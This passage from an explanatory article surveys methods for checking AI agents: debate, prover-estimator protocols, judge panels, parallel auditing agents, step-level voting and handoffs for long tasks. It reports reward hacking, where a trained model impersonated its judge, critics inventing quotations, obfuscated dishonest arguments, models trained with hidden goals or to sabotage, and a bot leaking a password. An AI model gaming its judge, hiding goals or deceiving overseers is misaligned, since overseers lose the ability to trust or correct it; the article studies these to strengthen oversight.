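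The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but the advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a final nine-point gap between groups that size.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. When the judges had no beliefs planted in advance, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. A company should therefore test its own judge with and without debate.

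### Training models to win

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train models. Once an agent has learned that honest answers win, a company can use its answers without holding a debate each time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), with a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge.

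Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. The stability matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a company without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

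The critic could exploit the judge too. With no limit on length, it won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions did not help, because its reward depended on the solver losing.

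A false criticism of correct work is also a lie, so these results are evidence against the idea that lies are always harder to argue for than the truth. They may also explain why rebuttals helped in one study but not in another. Elasky's critics had no reason to invent faults, so a reply added little. With Kenton's weakened judge and combative critic, letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the stronger judge.

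### Flaws that nobody can locate

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half of the range is wrong, because the theory gives him unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people, many about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, and called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

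Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of those claims is false, but neither can say which. Anyone who could reliably do so would be able to factor the number, which is far too hard.

The judge can't automatically side with a critic who claims an argument has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long, correct argument. Checking a few steps hardly helps, since a judge who checks 20 at random will miss the error 98% of the time if one step in 1,000 is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found no reliable way to tell arguments with a hidden flaw from honest ones, which can also be long and depend on every step.

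### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task so that it no longer has to locate the error. One debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
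3. The prover picks one smaller claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and larger errors earn more. Suppose exactly one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that claim in the same way, the estimator gives each part a 99% chance, and the error shrinks to one percentage point. The prover therefore earns very little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

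An honest prover can reliably win only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε

Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Someone would have to overturn ten of the 40 to remove the majority. If the ten are chosen at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being overturned and the majority always disappears, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 essential steps is much more fragile. One error in a random step gives each step a 1% chance of being wrong but always destroys the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

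This suggests how the auditor should phrase the question. Suppose all 40,000 payments are honest. The claim that none is fraudulent has a ρ of 40,000 when measured over all the payments at once, because a single fraud would refute it. The claim that fewer than 1% are fraudulent has a ρ of only 100.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every smaller question, can expect a payoff of at least

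1/ρᵈ⁺¹

where d is the number of levels. Against any prover, some estimator can hold the average payoff to the share of questions the prover answers correctly, multiplied by this same amount, plus a small error. Honesty therefore pays more. The second guarantee does not need stability, so if the only available arguments are fragile, the protocol rejects a true claim rather than accepting a false one.

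Training could still take many debates and a lot of computation. With ten smaller claims per level, five levels and ρ = 4, it would need on the order of 4⁵, or about 1,000, debates to get a useful signal, compared with 100,000 if the opponent picked claims at random. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims per level. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so a practical debate would have to split the payments into a few groups at a time.

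The guarantee also concerns average payoffs rather than each verdict, and it helps only if training finds the strategies the theory rewards. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the stability condition further.

### What a panel of similar judges can certify

A company could avoid argument altogether and ask several models to judge the work separately. The nine judges in Kohli's study, which provided only 2.18 effective votes, included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The mean correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. These counts follow from the accuracy rates that Kohli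 reports for 1,000 items:

| Panel's votes | Items | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 319 | 29 (9%) |
| At least one judge disagrees | 681 | 251 (37%) |

Agreement is therefore useful evidence, but much weaker than it looks. A company that accepted only unanimous verdicts would send 68% of items to a person and still get 9% of the rest wrong, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of these and split between the two wrong answers on the other 22, so referring disagreements to a person would catch only those 22.

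The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When the task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers, the best judge was right 95.5% of the time and the panel 92.7%. Giving some judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of the 51 shared errors may not be errors, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and a judge marked wrong may have sided with a human minority. But the judges were about as correlated on the chatbot test, which had fixed answers. Goel and colleagues' results on similarity suggest that judges will often also resemble the model that did the work. If they do, they may approve its mistakes because they share them.

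A panel can also vote after a debate. When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' verdicts into group votes, accuracy after the debate was 62.5%, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Individual judges in the same pool were right about 61% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate, not the vote. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

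Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The researchers had told about half of these judges to hold a false belief, so the test is a better measure of how panels handle planted errors than of their normal accuracy.

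### Many investigations, one confirmed finding

Judges on a panel all review the same finished work, whereas separate investigators can look in different places, and a single success may be enough. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Marks, Bricken and colleagues, July 2025) describes Anthropic's automated auditors. In one test, an agent had to discover a hidden goal that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

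A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, much as a revision loop can keep returning to its first draft. When the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A majority vote would have worked poorly because most investigations failed.

Pooling still fell short of what independent investigations could achieve. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. If the system ran more than a few investigations, either the agents often missed the goal for the same reason or the combining agent failed to recognise some correct findings.

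An investigation that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and the audit detects such goals 42% of the time with no false alarms. A clean result lowers the auditor's estimate only to 37%.

Later work is somewhat encouraging on easier cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., January 2026), a person and an auditing agent together examined five models. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour. Two harmless models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. Anthropic has since released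 AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on many more cases.

### Choosing between the three

Suppose one of the 40,000 payments is fraudulent, and each of nine agents independently has a 20% chance of finding it. If the agents vote on whether the records contain any fraud, a majority votes yes only 2% of the time. If each agent lists the payments it suspects, the fraudulent one is on at least one list 87% of the time. Under the common-shock model with a correlation of 0.3, the 87% falls to 67%, which is still far better than the vote.

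The lists work because the auditor can confirm a finding. If every agent also names three innocent payments, the auditor has 27 extra payments to check, well under the 200 they can check in an afternoon. Without a way to confirm findings, the auditor couldn't tell the 27 false alarms from the real finding, if there was one.

A debate is more useful once someone has identified a suspicious payment and the two sides disagree about what it means. A single critic would have found the fraud only 20% of the time, but it can show the auditor which date or document would settle the disagreement. This works only if the auditor checks that evidence instead of trusting the more persuasive side.

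A panel suits judgements that nobody can check quickly, such as whether a report is misleading, as long as its members tend to make different errors.

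## How should the two be combined in long tasks with real consequences?

Errors compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time. At 99.99% per step, the 1,000-step task would succeed 90% of the time. A vote on the finished result does little for the longer task, because almost every run will have gone wrong somewhere. A critic reading the finished result would have to find a mistake made hundreds of steps earlier. So the checks have to happen during the task, which usually means combining the two patterns.

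### Voting at every step

Meyerson's group at Cognizant AI Lab built an extreme version, a system called MAKER. In Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, the task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not write out long reasoning, got every move right. Each move worked as follows:

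1. A fresh call to the model received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, but no other history.
2. The model returned the next move and the position that would result.
3. A program discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
4. The system kept drawing samples until one answer led every other by three votes. That answer became the input to the next step.

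The third step removes responses that are more likely to be wrong. When the model wrote more than about 700 tokens for such a simple move, its error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to about one in ten.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, and each sample is independently right with probability p. A vote that stops when one answer leads by k is then wrong with probability

1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

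The earlier result for a majority that leads by a given number of votes applies here. An ordinary vote fixes the number of samples and accepts whatever lead results, while MAKER keeps sampling until one answer has the required lead. At p = 0.99, a required lead of three gives a 64% chance of at least one error in a million steps, and a lead of four reduces that to about 1%. The lead of four takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average, because the first four votes usually agree.

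Small steps are essential to this method. If each sample covered 1,000 steps instead of one, only about one sample in 23,000 would be right throughout, so the vote would need very many samples before the right answer could build up a lead.

### Why few tasks are this tidy

The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, every step had exactly one right answer, and a short list gave the next agent everything it needed. A few lines of ordinary code could have solved it, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can reliably follow clear instructions. They mostly leave planning, which is harder, to future work. An agent investigating a supplier, by contrast, has to decide which files to open, and two good investigations may involve different ones.

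The errors were also nearly independent. In two runs on 10,000 sample steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full task, however, more steps began with two wrong votes than independent errors would produce, especially when a program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

One step needed 18 votes. Some samples read a list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 on top of disk 2. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes between two wrong answers and made it easier for the right answer to get more votes than either.

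A single step that most samples get wrong would ruin the whole task, and a step involving a convincing forgery could easily be one. If samples are right only 40% of the time on such a step, voting until one answer leads by three gives the wrong answer 77% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises that to 84%.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places MAKER within a general theory in which checks between small subtasks keep errors in a long chain close to zero. But the theory covers agents that fail by returning nothing and leaves out agents that are confidently wrong, which are the main danger here.

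### When to hand work to a fresh agent

MAKER starts every step with a fresh context and loses nothing, because only the position of the disks matters. In most tasks, the old agent has to summarise its work for the new one, and the summary may leave something out. Anchan and Sen model the trade-off between letting the context grow, which makes each step less reliable, and handing off to a new agent, which loses information each time.

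In one example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff summary takes 300. A fresh agent gets about 1% of transactions wrong. A single agent that keeps everything in its context gets 5% wrong by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. Each handoff adds a risk of about 2%.

Anchan and Sen measure risk as the negative logarithm of the chance of success, so that the risks of successive steps add up. Let h be the risk from one handoff, λ the extra risk per token of context, s the length of the summary and n the number of tokens each step adds. A new agent for every transaction then beats a single agent once the number of transactions exceeds

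2(h + λs)/(λn)

With h = 0.02 and λ = 0.000005, this is 2 × 0.0215/0.002 = 21.5, so the crossover comes at 22 transactions. But a handoff after every transaction pays the handoff cost too often. For long ledgers, the best number of transactions per agent is about √(2h/(λn)), or 4.5 here. The model gives these chances of reconciling the whole ledger correctly:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent for every transaction | New agent every five transactions |
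|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 5% | 16% |

These parameters are illustrative. If accuracy were the same at every context length, one agent would do at least as well in this model as several agents using handoffs, for tasks of any length.

Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on real runs of GPT-OSS-20B. Some transactions reversed or released an earlier one and named it only by its number, so the agent had to remember the amount or find it in the handoff note. The single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000. From such measurements, the model predicted a crossover at about 10 transactions. The final balance was right this often, with 100 ledgers of each length:

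| Transactions | One agent | New agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The system with handoffs did better than the single agent at every length, as predicted. All three lengths were beyond the predicted crossover, so the experiment did not test whether a single agent does better on shorter ledgers. The system with handoffs also generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, though about the same number on the longest. It still failed on 90% of the longest ledgers, so a company would also need something like MAKER's voting within each agent's share of the work.

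In a separate test more directly about safety, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text between an instruction and an arithmetic problem. The same model's arithmetic hardly changed, but in 25.5% of responses the model omitted the answer line that the instruction required, compared with none when there was no extra text. The number was right in 47 of those 51 responses. An agent could keep reading invoices correctly after it has stopped following the rule about phoning the supplier. Repeating the rule just before the decision should help, though Anchan and Sen did not test this.

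Handoffs also limit how long a chain can be. If each handoff had a 2% risk of failure, a chain of 1,000 would succeed about twice in a billion attempts, even if every vote in between were correct. A long chain should therefore pass on the original documents and use a summary only as a guide to them.

How a task is divided matters too. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which experts split a task with long price tables among several agents. Their design raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points. GPT-4o gained almost nothing from the experts' design (22.1 to 22.6), probably because it made too many mistakes even with a short context.

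### When a team makes things worse

Splitting up a task that does not divide naturally can do serious damage. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team, using nine models that included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had less to work with. These are some of the average success rates:

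| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team that debates | Separate agents, reports joined together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 49% | 44% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an item takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages. The worst team result was 17%, compared with 57% for the single agent, a relative loss of 70%.

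In the last column, the system joined the separate agents' reports without comparing them, so every mistake went into the result. The column therefore does not test majority voting.

Kim and colleagues also report that these separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. Those figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work the errors caused. Failure rates differed far less, at 63% for separate agents, 54% with a coordinator and 53% for one agent. Amplification on its own also did not significantly predict success once the analysis included other measures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a badly chosen structure hurts performance, but weak evidence about how fast errors spread.

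One way to stop errors from spreading is to check work before building on it. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes SeqCV, a system that has an agent write a short segment and then checks whether several different models support it. If they do, the segment becomes part of the context for the next one. If they don't, the system discards it and splits that part of the task into smaller pieces. Yao and colleagues report accuracy up to 30% higher than that of existing agent systems.

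Discarding the segment matters because models tend to copy from a wrong draft even after rejecting it. But a false claim that all the models make would still pass the check, and every later step would treat it as verified.

A handoff is a convenient place for such a check, because the checker can start with a fresh context. Suppose each of 20 stages has a 5% chance of error, and a checker catches 60% of errors and triggers one retry with the same 5% chance of error. The chance of finishing without an error rises from 36% to 65%. If the checker misses half the errors because it shares their cause, and catches 60% of the rest, the chance rises only to 48%. Anchan and Sen suggest that a checker with a fresh context shares fewer errors with the agent it checks, but they call this an untested hypothesis. Fresh and same-session reviews differed little in Song's experiment, which is a reason not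 to assume a large benefit.

### Parallel drafts, then one revision

For work that is hard to combine by voting, such as a written report, a system can generate several separate drafts and have a model write one final version from them. The drafts can't influence one another, and the final version can combine their findings.

In *Learning to Refine*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with four drafts on five sets of mathematics problems. With an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, the final version was right 39.4% of the time, the same as a majority vote on the drafts. Models with about 14 billion parameters or more gained more. The researchers then trained the 7B model both to solve problems and to combine flawed drafts, using a stronger model's solutions as examples. After training, the combined answer was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a vote among the four drafts and 71.1%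 for a vote among five. The vote among five is the fairer comparison because the model also writes five times when it combines four drafts.

The advantage came from problems that most drafts got wrong. When only one of the four drafts was right, the trained model found the right answer 60.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the vote. When all four were wrong, it still reached the right answer 5.9% of the time, while a vote can only choose an answer that appears in the drafts.

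Having a model write the final report from all the drafts would be valuable if only one run noticed a warning sign, such as an odd letter in a supplier's email address. But that model is also exposed to every draft's mistakes, and an attacker who controls one draft can try to use it to influence the report. A sensible compromise is to let the model combine the drafts, while an ordinary program checks their original recommendations and sends the case to a person if any draft recommended against the action.

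### One draft, then independent checkers

The opposite arrangement uses a single draft and many checkers. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (August 2026), Watts and Sokol had six copies of a model separately approve or reject each draft. If too few approved, the system discarded the draft and wrote a new one without showing the model what was wrong with the old one. This method closely resembles the recovery block from 1970s software, with a vote as the acceptance test.

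They ran two tests on old models. In the first, a user insisted on a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, and GPT-4o-mini gave in or made some other mistake 62% of the time. With checkers, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, and the cost was 6.6 times as high. In the second, an attacker tried to get a password out of a GPT-3.5 customer-service bot. The bot revealed it in 11 of 50 trial responses (22%) without checkers and in 3.2% of accepted responses with them. The fairer baseline for the second test is about 15%, the share of the 1,137 drafts in the main run that were unsafe.

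The checkers wrongly rejected only one safe response in the password test, so the extra safety reduced usefulness only slightly. Watts and Sokol give the approval threshold as four out of six, but their predicted failure rates match a threshold of three. Their simpler formula, which tends to understate the risk, predicts failure rates of 3.7% and 0.4% for a threshold of four, so a stricter rule might have done considerably better.

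They also estimate that enough checkers could reduce the failure rate to one in a trillion, at roughly 110 to 160 times the cost of a single answer. They extrapolated this from 100 sample responses in one test and 50 in the other, and each test used a single prompt. The estimate holds only if checkers approve some safe response more often than any unsafe one, and attackers will look for cases where they don't.

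Unlimited retries are especially dangerous. Suppose a forgery is so convincing that every draft recommends approval, and the checkers wrongly pass 10% of these drafts. With ten drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, and a system that retries without limit will eventually approve the fraud. For a payment, a single rejection should send the case to a person.

### Many proposals, one action

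Copying a whole agent is straightforward when the result is just an answer. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, ran three complete teams of GPT-4o agents at the same time on GAIA, a set of research questions that require web searches and other tools. When a model read all three teams' work and chose a final answer, the system solved about nine more of the 165 questions than a single team, at roughly three times the cost. Another version, which accepted the first answer to arrive and stopped the other teams, was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one team and about as accurate.

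Neither version would be safe if the teams could send payments. Three teams might pay the same invoice three times, and stopping the slower ones would not recall emails they had already sent. The chance that at least one run does harm also grows with the number of runs. The runs should only propose actions, and a separate process should carry out one approved proposal. This separation need not be expensive. In tests by Yang, Li and colleagues on office tasks that agents could not undo, choosing between two plans before acting cost about the same as an ordinary run.

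For the request to change a supplier's bank details, the procedure could be:

1. Five runs separately read the original email, the supplier's record, past invoices and the company's policy. They have no write access and cannot send messages or search the web.
2. Each run fills in a form with its recommended action, the new account number and its reasons. An ordinary program compares the complete proposals, so it cannot assemble a plan that no run recommended.
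3. Someone phones the supplier on the number that was on file before the email arrived. The program takes the result from the call log, so an agent's claim that the call took place is not enough.
4. If any run objected, the proposals differ or the call fails, the case goes to a person, together with the original documents and every run's reasons.
5. Otherwise, a single program makes the change. It first checks that nobody has altered the record since the runs read it, and it uses a unique case number so that a retry after a network failure cannot make the change twice.

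A rough calculation shows how the vote and the call support each other. Take 1,000 requests, ten of them fraudulent, and five runs that each catch 70% of frauds and wrongly flag 2% of honest requests, with an error correlation of 0.3 under the common-shock model. Suppose the call exposes 95% of frauds, regardless of what the runs missed, and that a person who reviews a case always decides correctly:

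| Procedure | Frauds that succeed (of 10) | Phone calls | Cases a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call only if a run objects | 1.4 | 82 | 0 |
| Call about every request, no agents | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Call about every request, and a person reviews it if any run objects | 0.05 | 1,000 | 82 |

Calls alone stop more fraud than using the agents to decide whom to call, because frauds that fool all five runs never trigger a call. Applying both checks every time stops far more, because a fraud must then get past two checks that rely on different evidence. The benefit would shrink if the same frauds tended to defeat both, as they might if the fraudster works for the supplier and answers the phone.

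Some existing approval systems lack this second source of evidence. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, can be set to let a second agent approve low-risk actions. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, Vaughan (2026) points out that the approving agent reads the same session and uses the same tools as the agent requesting approval, so a corrupted instruction or a false tool result misleads both. Vaughan considers this acceptable for much routine automation. Vaughan argues from the product's design and reports no measured failure rate, but the criticism fits the evidence that models judge their own recent work too leniently.

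In a long task, a company can save money by voting only before actions that are hard to undo. Suppose an agent's monthly review of supplier accounts takes 200 steps and ends in three payments. Running every step five times would add 800 runs, while repeating only the payment steps would add 12. But the five runs before each payment must go back to the original documents. If they all start from the agent's summary, and step 40 falsely recorded a phone confirmation in it, they will probably all approve the payment for the same wrong reason.
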